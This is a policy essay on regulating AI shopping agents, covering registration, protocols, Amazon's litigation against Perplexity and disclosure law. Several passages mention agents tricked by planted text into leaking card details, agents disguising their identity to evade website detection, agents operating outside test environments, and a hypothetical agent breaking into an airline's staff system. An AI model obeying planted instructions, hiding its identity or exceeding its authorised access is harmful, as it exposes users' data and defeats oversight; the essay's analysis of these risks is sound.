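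It is also unclear how the rule applies to agents built on another company's model. Many small providers send each request to a large AI company, whose model does the planning. The draft restricts transfers of a user's authority to an AI system "operated by another entity", and on a strict reading, such an agent could be making a transfer every time it plans a step. The provider would then need the traveller's specific permission to use its model supplier, and the supplier would owe the traveller a duty of loyalty. A more natural reading is that the model is a tool and the authority stays with the provider. The FTC would need to state this, because the strict reading would burden these small providers but not companies that run both the agent and the model.

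The draft also treats people who run an agent only for themselves as providers. A traveller who installs an open-source agent on a home computer would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a large platform's interface. Protecting the traveller from a disloyal provider makes little sense here, because the traveller is the provider. But a home agent can still be hijacked, and the marketplace it deals with has some interest in knowing whose it is.

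Self-attestation might only require filling in a web form. Certification would be much harder for someone who changes their agent's settings every weekend and can't pay for an assessment. If 100,000 people registered agents in one month, the FTC and its certifiers would have to evaluate more than 550 a day to finish within 180 days. Lawmakers could instead require registration only for personal agents that make more than a set number of requests. That would exempt most hobbyists, but a criminal could stay below the limit by spreading an attack over many agents.

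### How a protocol becomes compulsory

The June draft would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that develops technical standards but does not generally enforce them, choose the protocols. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, NIST would have to identify open protocols that make common online services, including shopping and personal finance, more accessible to agents. Where none exist, it would publish model standards. Davis Wright Tremaine mentions the Internet Engineering Task Force, the Internet Identity Workshop and the engineering association IEEE as groups whose work NIST might use.

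NIST would also have to cover what the draft calls "verifiable delegation". This includes credentials that limit an agent's authority, checks on the agent's identity and registration, immediate withdrawal of permission, and records an auditor can inspect. AP2 already provides signed limits and receipts but is weaker on withdrawal, so NIST would probably have to supplement it.

Read literally, the draft's definition of an open protocol might exclude A2A and AP2. The protocol must be publicly available and free of licence fees and patent restrictions, which seems sensible. But it must also govern how large platforms exchange data with each other, and A2A and AP2 mainly connect agents with sellers. The definition also doesn't cover who runs the lists that a protocol depends on. A company could publish a specification for anyone to use and still decide, through its directory, whose agents to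 accept.

The June draft would not require anyone to use a protocol just because NIST had identified it. The FTC could require it in the regulations that implement the bill. Certifiers could also require it, and a provider would then have to adopt it to get the presumption of compliance. A large platform could include it in the security standards it sets for visiting agents. And if nearly every careful provider used the same method for cancelling permissions, a provider that did not might struggle to show that it had taken the care of an ordinarily prudent person.

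A voluntary standard can therefore become hard to avoid without any legislator voting to require it. One advantage is that technical bodies can revise a standard faster than Congress can amend a law. But people who object may not know when or where to do so, and the technical decisions are already made by the time a certifier or platform adopts the standard.

Without waiting for the bill, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. Early documents connected with this work included a request for comments on how to secure agents and a proposal for a project on how to identify and authorise them. They did not approve any agent or make any protocol compulsory.

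### What China's policy requires

On 8 May 2026, China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration), its economic planning agency (the National Development and Reform Commission) and its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*. Xinhua's official English notice, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls the document "implementation guidelines".

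The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains no start date for compliance and no penalties. It mostly directs officials to study, explore, encourage or support something. Separate Chinese rules on human-like AI have a start date of 15 July 2026, which one commentary mistakenly gives as the date the Opinions became enforceable.

The Opinions include the registration platform among the things to explore. It would give agents digital identities, make them searchable, and hold declarations of what each agent can do. Users could also look up an agent's developer, interface protocols and any compliance certificates. An airline would learn more from this than from a bare list of registered companies. But the Opinions do not say that an agent must be on the platform before it can trade, or that anyone would check the declarations, so an entry might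 be more like a business directory listing than a licence.

The two available translations differ on which protocol standards the agencies promote. Geopolitechs has "agent interoperability protocols (AIP)", which sounds like a general category. Sinocism, which prints the Chinese beside the English, has "the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP)", a particular protocol offered as an example. If Sinocism's translation is right, the state is backing a named protocol, whereas the US bill would leave the choice to NIST. In both translations, the agencies promote the standards but do not order companies to use them.

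The Opinions come closer to compulsion in healthcare, transport, media and public security, where they support the drafting of mandatory standards. Chinese law also has recommended standards, but companies must follow mandatory ones once an authority adopts them, whatever the legal force of the Opinions. An agent that sells airline tickets might come under a transport standard, depending on how the drafters define the field, but most other shopping agents probably would not.

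The Opinions also divide agents by risk. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the Cyberspace Administration and the relevant regulators would decide where companies may use agents, and could require testing, recalls and filing with the authorities. For everyday entertainment and office work, the document relies on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow platform rules. A shopping agent is hard to classify because choosing shoes looks like everyday use, but paying for them involves the user's bank account. The Opinions leave that classification to later decisions.

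Further rules may follow. According to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, the State Council's 2026 legislative plan calls for faster progress on AI laws. The government can also use other powers in the meantime. Just over two weeks before the Opinions appeared, its foreign investment review body blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, which makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal.

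### How quickly an approver can act

A register based on self-attestation can admit an agent the same day. An evaluation takes longer, and the June draft's 180-day limit is long given how fast agent software changes. Certifiers could shorten the wait because several can work at once, and Warner's section-by-section summary gives faster vetting as a reason for having them.

Speed matters in removing providers as well as in approving them. Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) proposes a system that can approve new services swiftly and "quickly curtail" those that betray consumers' trust. The June draft sets a deadline for evaluating providers but none for removing them. A provider accused of wrongdoing will reasonably want to see the evidence and answer it, which could take months. An emergency suspension followed by a prompt hearing would protect users sooner,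 but it would sometimes stop an innocent provider from operating.

Standards usually take the longest, because companies with different interests have to agree on them. The draft gives NIST 180 days, which would be quick for writing a new standard but may be enough for choosing among existing ones. NIST would have to make this choice only once, with no duty to review it later. A2A, MCP and AP2 all changed during 2026, so NIST's list could need revision before the FTC finishes its regulations, which are due within a year.

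### Who the approver answers to

The FTC knows how to investigate companies that mislead consumers, but testing AI agents takes different skills. The June draft has the FTC write the regulations with the main federal regulators of consumer finance and banking, which would help with payments, and gives the technical work to NIST and the certifiers. This split is reasonable, though it leaves the FTC dependent on others to judge whether an agent is safe.

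Goodman's main political worry is the FTC's independence. Congress designed the agency so that a president could not dismiss its commissioners over policy disagreements. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. Goodman argues that some of the bill's provisions, especially the registration requirement, may rely on the FTC being more independent than it now is.

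Registration is more exposed to political interference than ordinary enforcement. The FTC has to identify a violation and be ready to defend its case in court to fine a company, but it might be able to hold up a registration just by acting slowly. A president who disliked an AI company could have its application sit for 180 days while a rival's was approved in a week, and the delay alone would harm the company. Automatic registration for anyone who completes the declaration would remove much of this power. The FTC would still have discretion over deregistration, and the low threshold in the June draft gives it many violations it could cite.

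Independent certifiers would give the president less direct influence over the approval of individual agents, but the FTC decides which certifiers to recognise. Certifiers also need income, and the June draft disqualifies any that a single provider or platform owns or controls, or that get most of their revenue from one. A certifier that received 30% of its income from each of three large agent companies would pass this test, although offending any of them could cost it that income. If providers choose and pay their own certifiers, they have a reason to look for a lenient one. Davis Wright Tremaine say that the FTC would set requirements for certifiers, which could include random assignment or a wider limit on income from the industry.

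In China, the agencies that would govern agents are also responsible for promoting their use. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026) describes the Opinions as a measure to carry out the State Council's "AI+" policy, which aims for more than 70% adoption of agents and other new AI applications by 2027. A regulator with that target has a reason to approve agents quickly, but also a reason to avoid scandals that would put people off using them, so approval would not necessarily be lax. But an agent company that the government favoured would have little protection if the government later became hostile to it, since the same officials would make both decisions.

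Standards bodies tend to have the most technical knowledge, because the companies that build the systems do much of the work. Their reliance on these companies is also a weakness when they act as approvers. The FIDO Alliance, for example, is building on designs from Google and Mastercard, which understand the problems better than most regulators do but also sell services that depend on what the alliance decides.

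### When an approved agent changes

A week after an agent is approved, its provider might replace its model, add a tool or rewrite its instructions. Any of these changes can affect which ticket the agent buys. The June draft requires certifiers to reassess agents periodically, but it does not specify how often or require providers to report updates or register again.

Updates to an agent are less of a problem for registration than for certification, because registration records which company is responsible for the agent, and that remains true after an update. The provider must also maintain reasonable measures to keep its agents within their duties, whichever version is running. An airline that sees a valid registration knows whom to complain about, but learns little about how the agent will behave today.

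A certificate based on tests is a stronger claim, but an update to the agent can make it false. The certifier could issue the certificate for an exact version, identified by a hash of the software, and the agent could present both the certificate and the hash. The airline, however, cannot see which version is running on the provider's computers, so it would have to trust the provider's report unless the certifier could inspect the live system. The hash would also change with every trivial correction, and it could stay the same when the agent's behaviour changed if the model ran on another company's servers.

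Certifiers could instead require a new test after each significant change, much as Kadaboina would have a changed agent go through a service's terms again. But testing takes longer than going through terms, and the delay could make agents less safe. If a provider discovered that planted text could trick its agent into leaking card details, it would have to leave the flaw open until the certifier had tested the repair. A better rule would let the provider install security fixes at once and have them tested afterwards, but require a test before the agent gets new powers, such as spending without confirmation.

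Approved protocols raise a milder form of the same problem. Anyone can read a published protocol and compare its versions, so an approver can know which rules it has approved. It still has to decide whether to review each new version itself before companies start using it or leave approval to the body that maintains the protocol.

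## How unapproved agents can be kept out

A list of approved agents has no effect unless someone refuses to deal with agents not on it. In the flight sale, the airline or marketplace can block an unapproved agent from its website, and the payment provider can withhold the money. The company that supplies the agent can bar it from the site or shut it down. The traveller can stop using it, perhaps because the airline has threatened to close the traveller's account.

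### What a website can see

When a browser requests a page, it sends a line of text called a user-agent string, which names the software making the request. If the string names an AI agent, the website can block the agent or send it to a separate entry point. Amazon's terms of service rely on such labels. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the terms require agents to identify themselves and use only the public parts of the site, which exclude customers' accounts.

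However, the software's developer decides what the user-agent string contains. Amazon alleges that the agent in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, sends the same string as Google Chrome. According to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*, Amazon also observed that other browsers with built-in agents use distinct strings. Websites can also publish a file called robots.txt, which asks automated visitors to stay away. Amazon extended its file to cover several large AI companies in August 2025, but these instructions are advisory, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*.

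Without an honest label, the website has to guess whether a visitor is an agent. An agent working inside the traveller's own browser is hard to tell from the traveller, because its requests come from the same computer, internet connection and logged-in account. The agent may move through pages in an unusual way, but so do some people, including those who navigate with a keyboard or a screen reader.

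Mistakes in detecting agents can turn away many customers, because most visitors are people. Suppose that agents make 2,000 of a website's 100,000 daily visits, and that a detector flags 90% of those visits but also 1% of visits by people. It would flag 1,800 visits by agents and 980 by people, so more than a third of the flagged visits would be from human customers.

Signed agent traffic, as in Visa's scheme, solves part of this problem. The website can confirm that a request comes from a listed agent, and an impostor can't copy the signature the way it could copy a user-agent string. But a missing signature doesn't show that the visitor is an unapproved agent, since people don't sign their requests either. If half the agents in the example began signing, the detector would catch 900 of the remaining 1,000 and still flag 980 people, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

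The website could ask every unsigned visitor for extra proof, but that would inconvenience all its human customers. It could instead encourage signing by giving signed agents faster service. Faster service gives developers a reason to sign only if they expect the website to let their agents in, and Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main issue in the dispute was how Comet divides its work between computers. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group and its allies filed in support of Perplexity, describes three components: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, which fetches pages from Amazon; the Assistant, an optional agent that works inside the browser; and an AI system on Perplexity's servers.

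If a user asks for a particular kettle, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The AI system there works out the next step and sends back an instruction, such as which link to follow. The Assistant carries it out in the browser, which contacts Amazon. Perplexity therefore directs much of the shopping without its servers contacting Amazon's. The user's password stays on their computer. After login, the browser holds a cookie, a string of characters that Amazon uses to recognise a returning customer.

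Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the store. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of evading its attempts to identify the agent and of putting customers' data at risk. It also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add a product to an existing delivery. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity replied that easier shopping would mean more sales, and that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads".

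Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 in a federal court in San Francisco under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. For the federal claim, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain Perplexity while the case continued.

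On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted the injunction. Users had given Comet permission to enter their accounts, but according to The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit*, the judge thought this did not necessarily mean that Amazon had authorised the access. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, required it to destroy the data it had obtained there.

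The order never took effect because the judge delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, then paused it, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. Trade associations for US airlines and retailers were among the outside groups that filed briefs, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026).

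### Why the appeals court ruled for Perplexity

On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The Ninth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

The panel began with the word "whoever" in the CFAA, which punishes whoever intentionally accesses a protected computer. The word means a person or a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The panel therefore had to decide whether the user or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers.

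The panel relied on *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that defines "access" as entering a computer system or a part of one. It held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions, as Perplexity had done, is not by itself entry. The user's browser had entered Amazon's system, so it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Amazon's refusal to authorise Perplexity did not matter under the CFAA if Perplexity had never entered.

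The judges also considered what a ruling for Amazon would mean for shoppers. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, so users who helped Perplexity gain unauthorised access might have committed a crime. Courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal statutes in favour of defendants, and the judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI browser.

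Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016). Power Ventures ran a service that brought together people's social media accounts, and it kept using Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. Amazon had given Perplexity a similar instruction. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the ruling as allowing a platform to revoke a company's access even if users have willingly shared their logins.

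The panel found that the earlier case, about Power Ventures, was not a close match. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that Power Ventures' own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that the 2016 decision focused on authorisation and assumed, without much analysis, that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook's servers. A 2022 case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension passively collected data that Meta had already sent to users, did not match either, because the Assistant does more than collect data.

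The claim under California law failed for the same reason, although that law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer. The panel said the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access. This part of the reasoning seems weaker, because a company whose servers determine each step could plausibly be said to cause the access.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not find customers the best price or product, but the panel thought customers would blame the Assistant for that. Amazon's evidence of security risks was limited too. The panel was judging only whether Amazon was likely to win, so a trial with fuller evidence could turn out differently.

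Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, leaving that ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Eleven days later, Amazon returned to the trial court with an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something contrary to what its own servers showed. The accusation would be most damaging if it concerned which computers contact Amazon, because the August ruling depends on that.

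### Agents that run on a company's servers

Suppose the traveller types a request into a phone app, and a computer in the provider's data centre logs in to the airline's website. The agent is still a tool, but the provider's machine contacts the airline directly. This makes the argument that only the traveller entered the airline's system much weaker, and *Power Ventures* a closer match.

The panel left this question open. Cooley expect that a court could find that the company itself had accessed the website if its servers contacted the website's servers directly, or if it had more control over its agent. But the result is uncertain. Eric Goldman, whose law blog published McCarthy's analysis, points to a copyright case about Cablevision's remote video recording service. The court held that customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. A provider could similarly argue that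 when a traveller asks its agent for a ticket, the traveller accesses the website.

For now, developers have a legal reason to keep agents on users' devices, which Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, calls a potentially powerful incentive. This design has some benefits for users, whose passwords can stay on those devices, but it is also the hardest for websites to recognise. An airline might have a strong hacking claim against agents it could already spot by their data-centre addresses, but a weak one against agents that look like its customers.

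### What terms of service still allow

The Ninth Circuit noted that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. Amazon relied on those terms when it began blocking Muse, Meta's newly launched AI assistant, on 20 September. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed".

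*Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) first reported that Amazon had blocked Muse. Meta had declined a request to remove Amazon from the assistant. Constantin recounts that Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse uses these details from secure storage without being able to see them. Amazon evidently had some way of recognising Muse without a label, so detection is possible, at least for a well-known agent. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

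The wording of Amazon's message matters because the contract is with the customer. If the traveller breaks an airline's terms by using an agent, the airline can cancel the booking, close the traveller's account or sue. A lawsuit over one ticket would cost more than it could recover, and few companies want to be known for suing their customers. Closing the account is quicker and may hurt the traveller more, especially if it holds years of loyalty points.

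This makes the principal fairly easy to punish but not necessarily to deter. Many customers won't know that the terms forbid agents, because most people barely glance at terms before accepting them, as Kadaboina's records showed. A clear warning when the agent arrives, like Amazon's, would deter customers more effectively than a clause in the terms. Someone who browses without an account may not have accepted the terms at all.

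A website can also sue the company behind the software for breach of contract, but it has to show that the company itself accepted the website's terms or is otherwise responsible for its users' conduct. LinkedIn succeeded with such a claim against hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn's public pages. The Ninth Circuit had ruled for hiQ under the CFAA, but Ropes & Gray recount that a lower court then found hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. Ropes & Gray also mention unfair competition and trespass to chattels (here, interfering with someone's computers) as possible claims over agents.

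Goldman recalls an older dispute that is closer to Comet. In 2007 Ticketmaster won on several legal theories against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce event tickets. As Goldman reads the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves while RMG gave them some continuing help. Goldman leaves open whether that case suggests that Amazon can still beat Perplexity on other grounds, or whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that Ticketmaster should have pursued the brokers.

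Goldman also worries that if websites rely more on their terms of use, people could face legal trouble for visiting a site without first checking whether it allows their software. A website under attack does need some legal power to turn visitors away, but operators given such a power tend to claim too much.

### A gate set by statute

The AI AGENT Act would let large platforms turn away an agent because its provider had not registered with the FTC. A marketplace would only have to check the register, rather than prove that the provider had entered its computers, caused a loss or accepted a contract.

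The bill would also give Perplexity and Meta a much stronger reason to sign their agents' traffic than any court ruling has so far. Under Amazon's current policy, an agent that identifies itself risks being blocked. The bill aims to open large platforms to registered agents, so a registered provider would gain access by identifying its agent.

An unregistered agent could ignore the special interface and use the pages meant for people. The marketplace would then again have to guess which visitors were agents and enforce its terms against them. Requiring registration would work best if the interface were clearly better than the ordinary pages, for example by giving complete prices and quick replies. If the interface were slow or left out the cheapest fares, even registered providers might prefer to use the ordinary pages.

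### Refusing the payment

Payment companies can stop an agent that a website has failed to block. A card issuer can decline the purchase, an AP2 payment provider can withhold the payment credential, and Visa can remove the agent from its directory. These companies already screen payments for fraud within seconds, and they know who holds the account. They can also act across borders more easily than most regulators.

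Banks see little of what happens before a payment. If a browser agent buys a kettle with the card saved in the user's Amazon account, the bank receives an ordinary Amazon payment request from a regular customer. It can decline the payment, but it has no obvious way to tell whether a person or an agent placed the order. If the bank tried to refuse unapproved agents, it would have to either let most of them through or block many of its own customers.

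Commerce protocols help by labelling purchases as made by agents, but most agent orders in Forter's data did not use one at checkout. Card networks could require merchants to report which orders came from agents, but merchants would still need a way to tell agents from people.

Refusing payment also doesn't stop agents that never pay. An agent could copy an airline's fares all day, or reserve seats and let the reservations lapse. Companies often pay for large purchases by invoice and bank transfer weeks after agreeing to the deal, so by the time a bank could refuse the transfer, its customer might already be bound by the contract. In these cases the seller needs its own controls, such as requiring a deposit before it holds a seat.

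### Making the developer answer

An agent's developer can often see more of what the agent does than anyone else can. If the planning happens on the developer's servers, as with Comet, the developer can record the sites the agent visits, block some of them, and change the agent for every user at once. Meta could presumably have removed Amazon from Muse with one update. Because Meta declined, Amazon had to find and block Muse on its own.

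The threat of liability gives developers a reason to use this control. On 25 September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that existing consumer protection and product liability laws should be enforced before anyone considers new ones. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, summarises Ferguson's message as being that companies are responsible for their agents. Ferguson criticised companies for describing agents as if they were people to escape responsibility for what the companies had caused.

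Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan infers that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. This is a commentator's prediction about how the FTC will enforce the law, and no regulation yet requires such logs. But the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments.

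Ferguson and the Ninth Circuit both treat agents as tools. Ferguson uses the idea to hold companies responsible, while the court used it to conclude that the user, not the company, had accessed Amazon. The two positions are compatible, because calling an agent a tool rules out blaming the agent but doesn't settle which person or company to blame. If an airline's sales agent invents a refund policy, the airline is the natural one to blame. But if a traveller's agent buys the wrong ticket, the traveller, the provider and the company that made the underlying model might all blame each other.

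Ferguson's record suggests that the FTC would be slower to pursue the maker of a general-purpose model. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson opposed penalising Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate fake reviews, because he did not think other people's possible misuse of the tool was enough to justify a penalty. The FTC cancelled its order against Rytr the following year. A company that runs an agent and sends it to a particular website is in a weaker position than Rytr was, because it takes part in the conduct.

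Hacking law is harder to apply when an agent does something nobody asked for. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, agreed in testimony to a Senate subcommittee that agents do not act independently of their creators. But the CFAA requires intentional access. If an agent sent to buy a ticket breaks into the airline's staff system, it may be difficult to prove that anyone intended the break-in.

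Liability is better suited to punishing harm than to enforcing a list of approved agents. Suppose an unapproved agent buys the right kettle at a fair price from a marketplace that had barred it. The customer is happy, so a consumer protection agency has little to act on. A law that made unapproved dealing an offence would fill this gap, but the regulator would still have to detect the deal.

### Self-hosted and foreign agents

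A traveller can download an open-source agent and run it at home with a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The FTC then has no separate provider to deregister, and the original developers cannot recall the copies or switch them off. Warner's draft would treat the traveller as the provider, but the FTC might not learn that the agent existed until somebody complained.

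Responsibility is clearer in this case because the traveller both runs the agent and instructs it. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the traveller is plainly the person accessing the website. But the traveller may be unable to pay for serious damage. A regulator would also have to pursue thousands of hobbyists one at a time, whereas a single order against Perplexity could affect every user of Comet.

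Websites and payment companies can still act against unapproved agents without knowing who built them. The most reliable controls apply to every customer. If an airline lets each account hold only two unpaid seats at a time, an agent using one account cannot hold fifty, even if the airline never detects the agent or looks it up on a list. Such limits work less well when one person controls many accounts, so they depend on how carefully the airline checks new customers.

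A foreign company with no office or assets in the United States could ignore an American court or the FTC and keep supplying its agent to Americans. American marketplaces could still block the agent, and American banks could refuse payments they recognised as coming from it. If the seller is also abroad, the buyer and the buyer's bank may be the only parties American authorities can reach.

The FTC could require a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the United States, who would receive complaints and answer for penalties, before its agents could use large platforms. That would give honest foreign companies a way to sell to Americans openly. A company planning to ignore the rules would not appoint anyone, and marketplaces would have to recognise its agents without help from the register.

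## What agents must tell the parties they deal with

Once the airline has let the traveller's agent in, each side's agent has information that the other side would like. A disclosure duty determines which facts an agent must reveal. Some disclosures protect the other side with little downside, but others mostly transfer money between the two sides.

### What an agent could reveal

At a minimum, an agent could disclose that it is an AI. This helps people judge how far to trust it and lets an airline apply its rules for software, but it can also lead people to treat the agent's principal worse. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), a field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, chatbots and salespeople phoned more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that didn't disclose what they were sold as much as proficient staff. When chatbots identified themselves at the start of the call, purchases fell by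 almost 80%. The effect may be smaller now that people are more used to AI, but a seller that expects a loss close to that size is unlikely to disclose voluntarily.

Naming the principal gives the airline someone to bill or sue, and makes it harder for one person to pose as fifty customers. An airline needs a passenger's name to issue a ticket anyway, so for a flight the timing matters most. If the airline learns the name before it quotes a price, it can quote more to a customer it recognises as someone who always buys in the end. Chan and colleagues warn that if records of agents' activity leak, attackers can pick out valuable targets and plant instructions on the websites those agents often use.

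Stating what the agent may agree to protects both principals. The airline learns whether the agent can buy a ticket or only ask about one, and the traveller is less likely to be billed for something the agent had no authority to buy. An agent using its user's login can pass for the user, so South wants agents to prove the authority they have received while remaining distinguishable from the user. But a full statement of authority would put the traveller at risk, because it would reveal the £200 ceiling to the airline.

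An agent could also state its purpose. An airline might welcome an agent shopping for one passenger and refuse one collecting fares for a competitor. A purpose can be more sensitive for the principal than a name. If an agent mentions a funeral on Friday, the airline can infer that the traveller will probably accept a high fare, and a company's questions to suppliers may reveal a product it has not announced. A stated purpose is also as hard to check as the reasons in Kadaboina's logs.

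The agent's record might include test results, past complaints and how often a person reviews its work. Chan and colleagues suggest that certificates could cover how an agent handles sensitive information. They also consider disclosing an agent's capabilities, because a strong agent may be better at tricking a weak one, and a user might want to avoid stronger counterparties. But fraudsters would also learn from the certificate which agents are easiest to trick. A duty to show a record would also disadvantage new providers, who don't have one.

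Bargaining limits are the most one-sided of these facts, since revealing them usually helps only the other side.

### What platforms would disclose in return

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* would require agents to identify themselves and their principals, and platforms to disclose what access they give agents, what they block and why.

The argument for the platform's half is that users can't choose well when blocking is covert. If an airline's website secretly gives a traveller's agent an incomplete list of fares, the traveller may blame the agent and switch to another, when switching airlines would have made more sense. The proposal also suggests that US law may already prohibit some of this conduct. A platform that appears to offer full access while secretly degrading agents' access might be deceiving its customers, which the FTC can punish.

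The argument for requiring agents to identify themselves is that a platform can't respect a user's choice of agent if it can't tell that agent from a scraper using a stolen login. The proposal includes purpose in what agents should identify, but its detailed version does not make this a separate duty. Instead, an agent would have to stay within the scope its user authorised. This avoids requiring a statement nobody can check, but it protects the airline less, because a user can authorise an agent to collect fares for resale.

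People can use some services without giving their name, as they usually can when searching for fares. For these services, the proposal would by default let an agent show that someone has authorised it without saying who. An airline could then distinguish authorised agents from other software, and travellers could look at prices anonymously.

A platform's disclosures are easier to verify than an agent's, because researchers can send an agent and a person to the same page and compare what each receives. The disclosures would need limits, though, since a platform that published exactly which behaviour triggers a block would help attackers avoid being blocked.

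### Which existing duties reach two agents

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's broader interpretation in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent that makes bookings, negotiates or buys things must disclose both that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether Article 50 requires an agent to name its principal.

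The duty mostly doesn't apply when agents deal only with each other. The Commission excludes "backend machine-to-machine calls" between AI systems, including agents, if the outputs are not meant to reach a person. For example, if the traveller's agent asks the airline's software for a seat map, neither has to disclose anything under Article 50. It is less clear whether the duty applies to an offer of £180 that the traveller's agent will pass on to the traveller, because the Commission does cover agents that reach people through other agents. If a provider cannot predict whether its agent will interact with a person, the agent should identify itself whenever such an interaction is reasonably likely. A cautious provider might therefore have its agent identify itself to everyone.

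People and software also need the information in different forms. The Commission does not accept a machine-readable mark on its own if the person cannot perceive it, so Visa's signature on a web request would not satisfy Article 50. A banner reading "You are talking to an AI" would satisfy it, but the airline's software would have to interpret the banner and could not verify it. An agent that may deal with either a person or software would therefore need both a notice people can perceive and a signature software can verify.

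In the United States, a California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot online to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale or to influence their vote. The law counts companies as persons, so an agent might conceivably break it by misleading an airline into thinking it was a human customer. But the law requires an intent to deceive, and it is hard to say whom the agent has deceived if only software reads its messages. Utah requires some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI if a consumer clearly asks. Maine forbids businesses to use chatbots in ways that would make a reasonable consumer think they were dealing with a human, unless they notify the consumer. The Utah and Maine laws are about consumers, and neither plainly covers an airline's agent talking to a consumer's agent.

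The UN's trade law commission covers dealings between agents more directly in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own law (UNCITRAL, 2024). Under Article 7, the parties can agree how to decide who is responsible for an automated system's actions, for instance by accepting a platform's rules. If they have no such agreement, an action counts as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose. The commission's guide explains that the article links an action to a person instead of to the system, and does not deal with verifying who sent a message. A court could use the article to hold the traveller responsible for a booking, but it does not require the agent to tell the airline who the traveller is.

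Article 8, which is optional, gives the principal a reason to disclose the agent's authority. Suppose a traveller's agent malfunctions and orders twenty tickets. The airline cannot rely on the order if the traveller could not reasonably have expected it and the airline knew, or should have known, that the traveller did not expect it. An airline that had seen a permission for one ticket would find it hard to claim it did not know this. It might therefore prefer not to see the permission, which is one argument for requiring sellers to check it.

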